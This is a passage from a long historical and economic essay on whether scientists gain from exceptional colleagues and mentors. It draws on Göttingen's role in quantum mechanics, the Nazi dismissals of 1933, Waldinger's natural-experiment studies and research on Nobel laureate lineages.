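| 29 July 1925 | Heisenberg, Göttingen | The new multiplication rule |
| 27 September 1925 | Born and Jordan, Göttingen | The rule in matrix form, with the formula for pq − qp |
| 7 November 1925 | Paul Dirac, Cambridge | The same formula, reached without Born and Jordan |
| 16 November 1925 | Born, Heisenberg and Jordan, Göttingen | The complete matrix theory |
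| 17 January 1926 | Pauli, Hamburg | The hydrogen atom from the matrix theory |
| 27 January 1926 | Erwin Schrödinger, Zürich | The wave equation, with the hydrogen atom |
| 25 June 1926 | Born, Göttingen | The meaning of the wave as a probability |

Dirac was 23 and worked mostly alone in Cambridge. His work was independent of Born and Jordan's but not of Heisenberg's, because he started from the proofs of Heisenberg's paper, which his supervisor had sent him. He then noticed that pq − qp resembled an expression in nineteenth-century mechanics. He reached the central formula about six weeks after the Göttingen group, so without Born and Jordan physicists would have waited only that much longer for it.

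Schrödinger worked independently of all of them, building on the French physicist Louis de Broglie's idea that particles of matter also behave as waves. He found an equation whose solutions gave the energies of hydrogen. His mathematics was familiar to physicists, and most preferred it. Within a few months he and others showed how to calculate Heisenberg's matrices from his waves. If Göttingen had produced nothing in 1925, a working quantum mechanics would still have arrived about six months later.

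This estimate may be too low, because Göttingen had also helped Schrödinger. Weyl, then a professor in Zürich, had taken his doctorate under Hilbert and showed Schrödinger how to solve the equation for hydrogen. Schrödinger also relied on Courant and Hilbert's 1924 textbook, which Jordan had helped to prepare. Without Göttingen's students and books, the work in Zürich might have taken longer.

The two versions may not have been fully interchangeable either. The physicist Rovelli thinks the matrix version was the deeper discovery, and he argues that the success of Schrödinger's waves misled people into thinking the wave itself was real. Physicists who regard the wave as real would disagree. On Rovelli's view, physicists without Göttingen would have had the right numbers at nearly the same time but might have understood them less well.

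Much of the material for the theory came from outside Göttingen. Heisenberg had trained in Munich under Arnold Sommerfeld, the leading authority on the light that atoms give off. He had then spent several months with Bohr in Copenhagen, funded by Rockefeller money, working with Bohr's assistant Hendrik Kramers on a formula for how atoms scatter light. Part of the Helgoland method came directly from that formula. The data came from laboratories across Europe. In 1968 Dirac said, in remarks that *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes, that he and Heisenberg had faced the same mass of spectroscopic measurements and that Heisenberg "found the proper way of handling it". Born had learned about matrices in lectures as a student in Breslau.

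Born's 1926 interpretation of the wave function depended partly on Göttingen. Franck's experiments next door had interested him in collisions, but matrix theory gave him no way to calculate how an atom deflects an electron. He therefore used Schrödinger's equation, which came from Zürich, and concluded that the wave gives only the probability of each outcome. He also drew on the idea of unpredictable jumps, which physicists in Copenhagen and Göttingen already shared.

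Göttingen physicists also failed to use some of the expertise around them. The American physicist Edward Condon, who was there in 1926, recalled that Born and Heisenberg had asked Hilbert about matrices. Hilbert said he usually met matrices when solving differential equations, and advised them to look for the differential equation behind theirs. They thought he had misunderstood the problem. After Schrödinger's papers appeared, Hilbert enjoyed pointing out that they could have found the wave equation six months earlier. Condon told the story decades later, and Hilbert may have embellished it, but it suggests that working near an expert helps little if his advice is ignored.

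The trio of 1925 soon separated. Heisenberg left for a chair in Leipzig in 1927, and Jordan went to Rostock two years later.

### The law of April 1933

Hitler became chancellor in January 1933. On 7 April his government issued the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service, which ordered the dismissal of Jewish officials and anyone whose loyalty to the new state was in doubt. It applied to university teachers because they were civil servants in Germany. Jews who had held their posts since before the First World War or had fought in it were exempt, at least on paper.

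The law hit mathematics especially hard because the field had many Jewish members. The historian in the History News Network's *Historian discusses new book on an academic exodus that saved lives* says so many Jews were in mathematics mainly because many other professions in Germany were closed to them.

The ministry removed Courant, Noether and the statistician Felix Bernstein on 25 April. Courant had fought in the war, but the exemption for veterans did not protect him. Otto Neugebauer, a historian of mathematics, replaced him as head of the institute and lasted one day. On 27 April three more teachers lost their posts, including Paul Bernays, Hilbert's collaborator in logic and Mac Lane's thesis adviser. Weyl was not Jewish, but his wife was, and he left at the end of the summer. Landau formally kept his post until that winter, when students boycotted his lectures and he resigned. Some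 of those who drove him out had trained at the institute. Mac Lane counts 18 mathematicians who left or lost their posts in Göttingen in 1933, and 23 in Berlin.

Among the physicists, Franck was exempt from dismissal because he was a veteran, but he resigned in protest. The ministry suspended Born, who went to Cambridge and later became a professor in Edinburgh. Robert Pohl, who studied the physics of solids, remained, and so did Prandtl, whose work on aerodynamics suited a government that was building an air force.

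According to a well-known story, the Nazi education minister asked Hilbert in 1934 how mathematics was doing in Göttingen now that it was free of Jewish influence, and Hilbert answered that there was no mathematics there any more. Undark's *A Math Lesson From Hitler's Germany* (2017) treats the story as folklore whose details vary between tellings. The reply is also an exaggeration, since Gustav Herglotz, an excellent analyst, never left, and the university later filled the other chairs with Helmut Hasse, Theodor Kaluza and Carl Ludwig Siegel. Hasse and Siegel were among the best mathematicians in Germany.

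The building and the library also survived, but Mac Lane says the former glory never returned, even after the war. Good professors and good facilities were therefore not enough to revive the centre. The loss of the old circle may not explain this, because the new professors worked under a dictatorship and then through a war, with few foreign visitors. Mac Lane also describes a struggle inside the institute, where one mathematician tried to have Hasse removed and condemned abstract work as "Jewish-liberal confusion".

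### Courant's institute and the Institute for Advanced Study

The exiles scattered too widely to form the same circle again. Noether went to Bryn Mawr, a women's college in Pennsylvania, and died in 1935. Bernays went to Zürich. Landau never found a new position and died in Berlin in 1938.

Courant came closest to rebuilding what he had lost at Göttingen. He joined New York University in 1934, when it had little mathematical research, and hired former Göttingen students, including Kurt Friedrichs and Fritz John. He also recruited young people already in New York, such as Peter Lax, who had grown up in Budapest. Military contracts during the Second World War paid for much of the growth, and the university later named its mathematics institute after him. The Conversation's *How one German city developed and then lost generations of math geniuses* calls it the top American institute for applied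 mathematics.

In New York, Courant kept Klein's combination of teaching, research and outside money, and it worked again with mostly different people. This is some evidence that Göttingen's organization mattered as well as its original members. But Courant's institute concentrated on differential equations and their applications. It had no equivalent of Noether's school, and no physics groups like Born's and Franck's grew up beside it.

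Weyl went to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which a family of department-store owners had founded in 1930. It paid its professors to do research and required no teaching. Its early members included Einstein, von Neumann and Veblen, and it invited younger scholars for stays of a year or so. For its first few years, its mathematicians shared a building with Princeton University's mathematics department and met the students there. The Institute moved into its own building in 1939.

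The physicist Richard Feynman, who began his doctorate at Princeton that autumn, thought the arrangement harmed the people it was meant to help. In *The Dignified Professor*, a chapter of his memoirs, he describes people freed from every obligation who feel guilty when no ideas come. They meet no experimenters and no students ask them questions, so nothing distracts or provokes them. In a passage that philogb reposted in *burned out*, he recalls that the Institute later tried to meet this objection by offering him a post shared equally with the university, but he turned it down.

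Others made similar complaints. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Institute, visited in 1935 and described its members to his brother as brilliant people, isolated from one another and helpless. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, compared what scientists did before and after joining the Institute, and judged that it had ruined more good scientists than any other institution had created.

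Hamming's comparison is unfair to the Institute. It hired people because they had just done something extraordinary, and most would have done less afterwards wherever they worked. A fair test would compare its professors with equally distinguished people who stayed at universities. Feynman's argument is also stronger for physics than for mathematics, which needs no laboratory. In 1948, for example, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős, both visitors at the Institute, proved the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers, without the advanced methods mathematicians had thought necessary. The proof came from the kind of quick exchange of results that Göttingen had been known for, although the two then quarrelled over the credit.

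## Do scientists do better work beside exceptional colleagues?

The dismissals of 1933 that broke up the Göttingen circle created a natural experiment, because they affected departments very unevenly. In 1933 and 1934, Göttingen lost 40% of its physicists and almost 60% of its mathematicians, but none of its chemists. If scientists do better work beside exceptional colleagues, the physicists and mathematicians who kept their posts should have published less afterwards than similar scientists in departments that lost nobody.

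The economist Fabian Waldinger looked for such a drop at German universities in *Peer Effects in Science* (2012). A 2009 draft of the paper describes his data. He used printed lecture calendars to find everyone who taught physics, chemistry or mathematics at 33 universities between 1925 and 1938. He identified the dismissed scientists mainly from a list that émigré scholars published in 1936 to help one another find jobs. He collected each person's papers in the leading journals and the citations to those papers over the next fifty years.

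The government dismissed 15.0% of physicists, who had received 64% of the citations to physicists' earlier papers. The 18.7% of mathematicians it dismissed had received 61.3% of the citations in their field. The 2009 draft gives slightly lower shares dismissed, 13.6% and 18.3%. The dismissed chemists were closer to the average of their field. Most of the empty posts stayed empty for years because the states did not want to pay a new professor's salary on top of his predecessor's pension. In November 1934 the physicist Max Wien complained to the education minister that 17 of 100 professorial chairs were vacant, when two or three would have been normal.

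### How Waldinger separated the effect of colleagues

To avoid mistaking selection for a peer effect, Waldinger compared each scientist with his own earlier record, using an equation of this form:

papers(i, t) = a · quality(t − 1) + b · number(t − 1) + age + year + person + error

The left side is the number of papers scientist i published in year t. "Quality" is the average yearly output of his colleagues, and "number" is how many colleagues he had. Both are measured a year earlier because conversations take time to lead to papers. The remaining terms control for his age, for changes that affected all German scientists in a given year and for his own lasting ability. The regression estimates a and b, the gains from better colleagues and from more colleagues.

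Waldinger calculated each colleague's output over the whole period, so a department's quality changes only when somebody arrives or leaves. In a department of three people who average 10, 15 and 20 citations a year, the first person's colleagues have an average quality of 17.5 and the third person's have 12.5.

Scientists also choose where to work, so some changes in a department result from its prospects. Waldinger therefore used only the part of each change that the dismissals caused. He also assigned scientists to the departments they had belonged to at the start of 1933, even if they later moved.

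Waldinger's method works only if the dismissals affected the remaining scientists solely through the loss of colleagues. Heavier teaching or disruption would have lowered their output and made colleagues look more valuable than they were. The more serious risk was that something else had raised output in the damaged departments and hidden a real loss. Waldinger found that scientists there were no more likely than scientists elsewhere to win promotion or research grants, or to have signed a public declaration of support for Hitler in November 1933. He found similar results for mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who could not have gained by taking over a dismissed colleague's laboratory. He also repeated the analysis as if the dismissals had happened in 1930, and found no sign that output in the affected departments had already been following a different trend.

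### The colleagues who stayed

Waldinger found no evidence that losing colleagues reduced the output of those who stayed, even when the lost colleagues were among the best in their field. He got the same result when he counted only colleagues with the same specialty. According to Clarivate, which owns the citation database he used, he had expected the opposite.

Onozuka (2012) reproduces the main estimates in a Japanese review of the paper. The table below shows those for the simple count of papers, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

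| Field | Extra papers a year if colleagues average one more paper a year | Extra papers a year for each additional colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | −0.05 (−0.12 to 0.01) | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.10) |
| Chemistry | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.02) | 0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) |
| Mathematics | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.08) |

The result for colleagues' quality is fairly precise. If the average output of a mathematician's colleagues fell from two papers a year to one, then at the top of the range he would publish 0.03 fewer papers a year, or about one fewer every thirty years. The evidence that the number of colleagues has no effect is weaker. All three estimates are positive, and at the top of the range for physics, losing five colleagues would reduce each remaining physicist's output by half a paper a year.

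When Waldinger weighted papers by their citations, the ranges became much wider. In mathematics, he estimated 0.32 extra citations for each extra citation that colleagues averaged, with a range from about −0.2 to 0.8. His data therefore show that able colleagues did not lead people to write many more papers, but the data are too imprecise to rule out that such colleagues led mathematicians to write better ones.

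The experiment also measured only the effect of losing colleagues, and only until 1938. A physicist who had worked beside James Franck for ten years kept what he had learned when Franck left. The study therefore estimates the value of working beside exceptional colleagues at the time, but a scientist's early years beside them may matter more. Onozuka also suggests that the lack of long-run data may be one reason no effect appeared.

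Other researchers have found mixed results. A study of economics and finance faculties by Kim, Morse and Zingales, described in the 2009 draft, found that good colleagues helped in the 1970s and 1980s but not in the 1990s. One suggested explanation was that cheap communication had made the local department less important. Waldinger doubts this, because he found no local effect in the 1920s and 1930s, when scientists depended on letters.

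The clearest disagreement comes from France, where a national contest determines where some academics work. Bosquet, Combes and colleagues, in a working paper for the Centre for Economic Policy Research, used the contest to separate peer effects from selection. They found that academics benefit from local colleagues of a similar specialty and age, even without writing papers together. Men gained most from other men, and the effect was about half as large for every other combination of sexes. Waldinger also grouped people by specialty, so the narrower groups may not fully explain why the results differ. Another possible explanation is that his study covers a dictatorship, where many people may have become careful about whom they talked to.

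### The loss of a co-author

In his drafts, Waldinger did find a loss of output in one group, scientists who had written papers with someone the government dismissed. In the 2008 draft, he estimated that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a physicist's output by 12.5% and a chemist's by 16.5%. He raised the physics estimate to 13% in the 2009 draft. He could not test for this effect among mathematicians because they rarely wrote papers together.

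Part of such a fall is automatic, because the pair can no longer write joint papers, so Waldinger counted only the papers that the remaining scientist wrote without the dismissed partner. These also declined when the partner had been very able, which suggests that the partner's advice or ideas had helped with other work. These figures are less secure than his result for local colleagues, because the published abstract leaves out co-authors and Onozuka's review describes only the analysis of departments. Another version of the abstract, though, states that professors' output depends strongly on their co-authors and that the local department matters mainly for doctoral students.

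*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) provides stronger evidence on co-authors. After 112 leading life scientists died early and unexpectedly, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Such deaths are close to random, and the study covers modern medicine and biology, so it is reassuring that the result points in the same direction as Waldinger's.

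The two studies point to different reasons for the loss. Waldinger found it only among people who had written with the dismissed scientist in the previous four years, as one would expect if they had lost an active working partner. But Waldinger's 2008 draft reports that an early version of the study of deaths found about the same decline among old collaborators as among recent ones. It also found that collaborators who worked in the same place as the star lost no more than those who worked elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that a star mainly benefits people who work on related ideas, and that physical or social closeness matters less. On this account, a star mainly contributes ideas that other people in the field can use.

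Some exceptional scientists help their colleagues more than others do. Oettl (2012), in *Reconceptualizing Stars*, studied the co-authors of 149 scientists who had died and measured each scientist's helpfulness by how often other people thanked them in papers. The quality of co-authors' work fell after the death of a helpful scientist, but did not change after the death of one who was highly productive and unhelpful. A recruiter who looked only at publication records would miss this difference.

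A star scientist can also hold other people back. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that after a star died, former collaborators published less in the star's field but outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Gathering the leaders of a field in one place could therefore increase their colleagues' output while discouraging rival approaches.

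Evidence from the First World War suggests that scientists benefit from access to leading research, apart from any benefit of working beside the people who do it. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied the wartime break in scientific contact and the boycott of German and Austrian scientists that followed. Scientists who had relied on leading research from enemy countries published fewer papers in top journals than those who had relied on research from home. The drop was about twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%. If scientists can get most of this benefit by reading papers and writing letters, a strong local department may add little.

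### Dismissed staff and bombed buildings

Even if the remaining scientists kept up their own output, the universities had still lost the dismissed scientists' work. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared how the dismissals and the Allied bombing of the Second World War affected the output of whole departments. Losing 10% of its staff reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings reduced it by 0.05. If departments' output follows a bell curve, the loss of staff would move an average department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the loss of buildings would move it to the 48th.

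A 2013 draft of the paper reports that departments that lost staff to dismissals were still behind in 1980, whereas bombed departments had recovered by 1961. The journal version confirms both estimates and the finding that only the loss of staff had a lasting effect.

Waldinger attributes the lasting damage to hiring. Star scientists attract other good scientists, so a department that lost its stars made weaker appointments when it eventually filled their posts. Those people stayed for decades and helped to choose their own successors. This explains how departments could lose ground for half a century even though the output of the scientists who remained did not fall. Suppose a department of ten loses two people who each wrote five papers a year, while the other eight still write two each. Its output drops from 26 papers a year to 16. If the two replacements also write two each, output recovers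 only to 20. If the stars had stayed, they might have attracted successors who wrote five.

Losing 10% of the staff and losing 10% of the buildings were not equivalent losses. The dismissed physicists had received about four times as many citations as their numbers would suggest, so the loss of talent was far more than 10%, whereas bombs presumably fell on good and bad laboratories alike. A department that loses a tenth of its buildings can also crowd into the rest, but it has no such option if it loses the only machine that can do a certain experiment. The results show that German universities could replace ordinary buildings more easily than exceptional people, but not that equipment matters little to research that depends on it.

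### Hiring a star

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *How Stars Matter*, followed departments of evolutionary biology before and after they hired a star. The output of the existing staff did not rise overall. It rose among those who worked on subjects related to the star's, but fell among the others. Most of the benefit came from later recruits, who were better than those the department had been able to attract before. The gain was largest at mid-ranked universities, perhaps because the top departments could already recruit almost anyone they wanted.

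This evidence is weaker than Waldinger's because departments hire stars deliberately. A university that has just received a large gift may hire a famous biologist and several good younger ones as part of the same plan, and a study would then attribute the effect of the money to the star. But the German departments lost their stars for reasons unrelated to their finances, and their later hiring changed as Agrawal and his colleagues would predict.

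These results may also help explain the advantage that Way and colleagues found for people hired by prestigious departments. A strong department can keep attracting strong people for decades, even if its members do little to improve one another's work. But if those people would otherwise have gone to another university, science as a whole may gain nothing.

### Inventors in large clusters

Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, tried to measure the gain for a whole country, using American patents from 1971 to 2007. He defined a cluster as all the inventors in one field in one city. Inventors produced more patents after moving to a larger cluster, and those patents received more citations. Doubling the size of the cluster raised an inventor's output by about 5%, and a tenfold increase raised it by about 17%.

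People may move when their careers are already improving, but Moretti found no rise in output before the move. He also studied Rochester, New York, where the camera company Kodak shrank after 1996 as digital photography replaced film. The number of inventors in the city roughly halved, and the productivity of those working for other companies in other fields fell by about 20% relative to that of inventors elsewhere. His general estimate implies a fall of only about 4%. Kodak's decline probably damaged Rochester in other ways, for example by driving away investors and specialist suppliers, so the loss of other inventors probably explains only part of the 20%.

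Moretti calculates that the United States would produce about 11% fewer patents each year if its inventors were spread evenly across cities, so clustering raises the national total as well as moving inventors between cities. The gain per person is small compared with the effect of having more people. Ten times as many inventors in one city, each 17% more productive, would produce about 11.7 times as many patents, and ten of those 11.7 come from the increase in numbers. A single laboratory may achieve a larger gain, because patents vary greatly in value and many firms in a city hide their work from one another.

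### Why a laboratory with one goal may be different

The German professors seldom worked closely with their colleagues. Physicists wrote about 4% of their papers in leading journals with another member of their own university's staff, chemists about 5% and mathematicians about 3%. Two professors could work in the same department for years on unrelated problems, and if one left, the other's work would be no harder.

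In a laboratory trying to build one device, people's tasks depend on one another. Suppose the device has five parts, each needing a different specialist. If one specialist leaves and nobody can take over, the other four cannot finish the device, however well they do their own work. An economist who counted each person's papers would miss this loss. The studies of co-authors come closest to this situation, but each measures how losing one partner affected a scientist who had other partners and projects.

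Scientists in the 1930s could also write to experts elsewhere, so they depended less on their immediate colleagues. Wartime secrecy largely removed that option. Physicists working on a secret weapon could discuss it only with people who were allowed to know about it, so the quality of those people mattered more than at a university.

Peer pressure may also be stronger when people work towards the same result and can see one another's progress. In *Peers at Work*, Mas and Moretti (2009) found that supermarket cashiers scanned goods faster when a quick colleague joined the shift and could see them working. A slow cashier leaves more customers for the others to serve, whereas professors with separate projects have much less reason to mind if a colleague works slowly.

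A shared goal can also make individuals easier to replace. A department head cannot order a professor to take over a dismissed colleague's research, but a laboratory director can move people to whatever task is holding up the project. A laboratory with several people able to do each job might therefore lose a star scientist with little delay. We cannot learn how often that happens from the university studies, because the professors in them mostly chose their own problems and worked at their own pace.

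## Do Nobel laureates train future laureates or select them?

When the Nazi government dismissed eminent professors, their doctoral students had more to lose than the professors' colleagues, because the students were still learning how to do research. People who think such training produces great scientists often point to Nobel laureates, many of whom studied under other laureates. In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman found that 48 of 92 American science laureates had been students or junior collaborators of someone who also won the prize. She interviewed 41 of the 56 laureates then living in the United States.

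The laureates said they could have learned most of the facts these masters taught them elsewhere. They valued seeing how a first-rate scientist worked, how good a result had to be before he accepted it, and which problems he thought worth years of effort. But the masters set the same example for students who never won the prize, so we cannot tell from the laureates' memories how much it helped.

Zuckerman credited both teaching and a mutual search, in which eminent scientists looked for outstanding students and ambitious students looked for the leaders of their field. In one of her counts, ten laureates had trained 30 of 71 American laureates. At least four things could produce such a pattern.

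| Explanation | What the master contributes | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A place for someone who would have succeeded anyway | Students of laureates were already better when they arrived |
| Training | Standards, judgement and technique | Students do worse if they lose a good teacher by chance |
| Access | Promising problems and rare equipment | Students succeed with tools and questions they could not have found elsewhere |
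| Nomination | Support when committees award prizes | Among equally good scientists, those with laureate friends win more often |

### Family background

Selection begins before students meet a master. Over half of Zuckerman's laureates had fathers who were scientists, science teachers, engineers or physicians. Such parents can tell a child who leads a field and how to approach them. Novosad, Asher and colleagues (2024) found that the average science laureate grew up in a household between the 87th and 90th percentile of socioeconomic status. They also found that cities where poorer children rise more easily produce more laureates, which suggests that many talented children never apply to a master.

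Bukodi, Goldthorpe and Steinberg (2024), in *Social stratification in science*, compared the family backgrounds of prizewinners and other Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. About two-fifths of the Fellows who had won a Nobel or a comparable international prize came from higher professional families, against about a third of the others. There were so few prizewinners that this gap amounts to five or six people. Family background therefore matters much more for who becomes an elite scientist than for who among them wins the highest prizes.

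### From Thomson to Rutherford's students

The most famous line of teachers and students runs through the Cavendish Laboratory, the physics department at Cambridge. J. J. Thomson, who discovered the electron, directed it from 1884 to 1919 and won the physics prize in 1906. His student Ernest Rutherford won the chemistry prize in 1908 and succeeded him.

The 1851 Royal Commission, a British body that funded young researchers, had selected Rutherford before Thomson taught him. He came from New Zealand in 1895 on one of its scholarships, and its *13 Nobel Laureates* lists him among the winners it has supported. The selection was not very precise, though, because the scholarship was first offered to a chemist, who turned it down.

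In 1898 Thomson recommended Rutherford for a chair at McGill University in Montreal. There, far from the main centres of physics, Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy showed that radioactive elements turn into other elements, and each later won the chemistry prize. In a 1901 letter to Thomson, described in Physics Today, Rutherford complained that he was isolated and missed the company of other physicists. After training at the Cavendish, he evidently didn't need exceptional physicists around him, though he may have been able to do the work without that training too.

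Access explains more of what happened after Rutherford returned to Cambridge. In 1920 he suggested that the atomic nucleus might contain a neutral particle, and his student James Chadwick searched for it for years before finding the neutron in 1932. That year John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium atoms with a high-voltage machine they had built with Rutherford's backing. All three won the physics prize. An equally able student in a department without the machine could not have done Cockcroft and Walton's experiment.

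Some links in the lineage are much weaker. City University of Hong Kong lists eleven laureates among Rutherford's students and assistants. One is Charles Wilson, who won for the cloud chamber, a device that makes particle tracks visible. He built it while Thomson ran the Cavendish and Rutherford was in Manchester. Another is Otto Hahn, who spent less than a year with Rutherford in Montreal and won for discovering nuclear fission more than thirty years later.

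A scientist can also find good problems by moving between workplaces instead of staying with one master. In *Recombinant Innovation, Novel Ideas, and the Start of Nobel Prize-Winning Work*, Ham, Quistorff and Weinberg (2025) followed laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine year by year. The expected time before they began their prize-winning work was 10.6 years, but it was about 2 years shorter for those who moved every two years than for those who never moved, and 2.5 years shorter for those who always worked in more than one place. Laureates chose when to move, and the best of them probably received the most offers, so the moves may not have caused the earlier start.

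### Academic family trees

*The Nobel Family* (2023), by the economist Richard Tol, links 696 of 727 laureates in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics in a single tree of teachers and students. The physicist Lord Rayleigh, who ran the Cavendish before Thomson, has 228 laureates among his academic descendants. A later count in *Nature*, reported in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people*, puts 702 of 736 laureates in one academic family.

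These totals are poor evidence about training. Tol traced each laureate's ancestors back until they joined the main family, and the tree reaches back 33 generations. Europe had few professors in the seventeenth century, so most scientists today, prizewinners or not, probably descend from the same few of them. The nearest common ancestor of 668 of the laureates is Emmanuel Stupanus, a professor in Basel. Historians remember him mainly for opposing the use of empirical evidence in medicine, so the laureates' skill at experiments is unlikely to come from him.

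Close relationships are more informative. Tol found 360 pairs in which a teacher and a student both won. Some laureates had several laureate teachers (the economist Esther Duflo had three), so fewer than half of the 727 laureates can have had a laureate teacher. That is close to Zuckerman's 48 out of 92, even though Tol mostly counted doctoral supervisors and Zuckerman also counted later mentors. Neither figure has a proper comparison group, which would require knowing how many equally able scientists with laureate teachers never won. Tol also found that the share of laureates with no laureate among their teachers or fellow students has risen over roughly the last forty years.

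### Nominations by past winners

There are more scientists of prize-winning quality than there are prizes. The sociologist Robert Merton called those who miss out the occupants of the "41st chair", after the French Academy, which has only forty seats. According to *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (2020), the congress that awards the Fields Medal, the highest award in mathematics, has stated that many other mathematicians had at least as much impact as the winners. When many candidates are equally good, a small advantage such as a friend's recommendation can decide the result. Past laureates can nominate candidates, and Zuckerman describes several who nominated their former students and lobbied hard for them.

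Tol (2022), in *Nobel begets Nobel*, compared economists who had won the prize with others whose work seemed good enough for it. Candidates were more likely to win if one of their students, or another student of their teacher, had already won. For example, Wassily Leontief won in 1973, three years after his student Paul Samuelson. A student's prize cannot have improved the teacher's training, so something other than training must explain this result. Tol thinks nominations play a part, because prizes won by a candidate's academic relatives did not consistently raise the candidate's citations. The committee may also honour several people in the same line of research once it has decided that the work is important.

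In Tol's analysis, candidates who had a laureate as a teacher were less likely to win. But these candidates often also had fellow students who won, which makes the two influences hard to separate statistically. When Tol left fellow students out, the effect of a laureate teacher became positive but too small to distinguish from chance. His list also contains only people who had already done outstanding work, so it cannot show whether laureate teachers help students reach that level.

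Prizes also change who wants to work with a scientist. *Analysis of Collaboration in CS Prizewinning with a Nobel-Turing Comparison* (2025) compares people who began collaborating with prizewinning computer scientists before the prize with those who began afterwards. A larger share of the later group went on to win prizes themselves. Winning a prize doesn't suddenly make someone a much better mentor, so the difference probably comes from stronger recruits or from the winner's influence with prize committees.

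### Comparing mentors

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to reduce this problem by looking at mentors before they won anything. They used academic genealogies of nearly 40,000 scientists and matched future prizewinners with mentors who had similar records and students of similar promise. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to win a prize, join the National Academy of Sciences or become highly cited. The most successful students chose topics different from their mentors', which suggests that mentors pass on skills more than subjects. A prize not yet won could not have attracted students, but a student might still have recognised an exceptional scientist whose record looked ordinary. The mentors could also help their former students win prizes later.

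Angrist and Diederichs (2025), in *Dissertation Paths*, found that selection may account for much of the apparent effect of good advisers. They followed about 8,000 people who took doctorates in economics and related subjects at eight leading American universities. Students of productive advisers published more. If this were because the advisers improved their students, and not because they attracted the best students already there, a university that employed more such advisers should see its students' average output rise. They found only weak evidence of a rise, and it was strongest for advisers who published a lot themselves.

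The evidence of training is stronger in physics. Kikuchi and Nakajima (2017), in *Evaluating Professor Value-added*, studied a leading graduate programme and used the arrival and departure of professors to separate the effect of teaching from that of selection. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised a student's research achievement by 0.54 standard deviations. The effect is large, but it comes from a single programme.

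### Students who lost their professors in 1933

The best causal test uses the dismissals of 1933 and 1934. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) studied a sample of 690 people with surviving records who earned doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. Using much the same measure of department quality as in his study of professors, he compared how students' careers changed in departments that did and did not lose good professors.

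| Outcome | Average for all students | Gain if faculty quality is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a leading journal | 24% | 13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 10 percentage points |
| Received at least one citation | 30% | 16 percentage points |
| Citations over a lifetime | 11 | 6.3 |

These gains are more than half as large as the averages. Waldinger found no such effect on established professors. A draft of *Peer effects in science* suggests this may be because they already had professional networks outside their university.

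Selection could still have affected the result if good students had avoided the damaged departments. This was probably a minor problem, because even students who graduated in 1938 had on average entered university in 1930, although many German students changed universities at least once. Waldinger found the same effects when he left out Jewish students, whose own careers suffered from persecution.

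The effect of a dismissal includes more than lost teaching. A student whose supervisor was dismissed halfway through a dissertation lost time and had to find a replacement. Ham and colleagues point out that the remaining students may also have had to compete harder for the professors who were left. And a dismissed professor could no longer help a former student get a chair at a German university, so part of the 10-point effect on becoming a professor may come from lost patronage. The effect on publishing a dissertation is better evidence of training, because publishing depends less on patronage.

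### How much could teaching explain?

Waldinger's study shows that good departments improved the careers of ordinary doctoral students, but it cannot show whether they turned good students into great ones, because only about 22 of the 690 students in the sample ever received more than 100 citations. The students were also in mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize.

We can roughly estimate how effective teaching would have to be to explain Zuckerman's figures. Suppose laureates had taught 2% of American scientists. Their students won about half of the prizes, so they would have won at roughly fifty times the rate of everyone else. Suppose also that research achievement follows a bell curve and that winning a prize requires being four standard deviations above average. On Kikuchi and Nakajima's estimate, a teacher one standard deviation better than average would make a student about eight times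 as likely to reach that level, and a teacher two standard deviations better would make the student about 55 times as likely. The larger effect would be enough to explain the whole pattern without any selection.

Teaching could therefore explain very little of the pattern or nearly all of it, depending on how much better laureates teach than other professors do. Nobody has measured this, and committees award the prize for research, though some brilliant researchers neglect their students. Selection and nomination certainly contribute something, given the students' family backgrounds and the lobbying that Zuckerman recorded. To measure the effect of teaching, researchers would need many students who gained or lost a future laureate as a teacher by chance. Prizes are so rare that even several thousand such students might include only one or two winners.

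## What did scientists who fled Nazi Germany add to American invention?

Many of the scientists dismissed by German universities after 1933 resumed their careers abroad. Raymond Fosdick, the president of the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote that Hitler could hardly have done more to make America the world's centre of mathematics if he had intended to. Fosdick was thinking of the émigrés' own work, but they also affected the Americans around them. A new professor may draw young people into a field, or may take a post that one of them would otherwise have held.

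### Where the academics went

*Persecution and Escape* (Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,370 Jewish academics who lost posts in Germany and traces the movements of 1,327 of them. Like the Nazi law, it counts anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent. By January 1939, 74% had emigrated, and by January 1945, 81% had. Among German Jews in general, only 31% had emigrated by 1939 and 51% by 1945. The Nazis murdered about 6% of the academics or drove them to their deaths.

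By 1945, 473 of the academics had settled in the United States, 246 in Britain and 67 in Palestine. Cambridge received the most (57), followed by Istanbul (51) and Oxford (44). The émigrés in America were spread thinly across universities. The New School in New York had the most, with 29, while Columbia, Chicago and Harvard each had between 20 and 25.

*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) gives a much larger number than Becker and colleagues. It cites a refugee agency that listed about 2,400 academics among the 133,000 German Jews who had reached the United States by 1944. The agency probably used a looser definition of an academic, since Becker and colleagues counted only people who had held academic posts in Germany.

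### Who managed to leave

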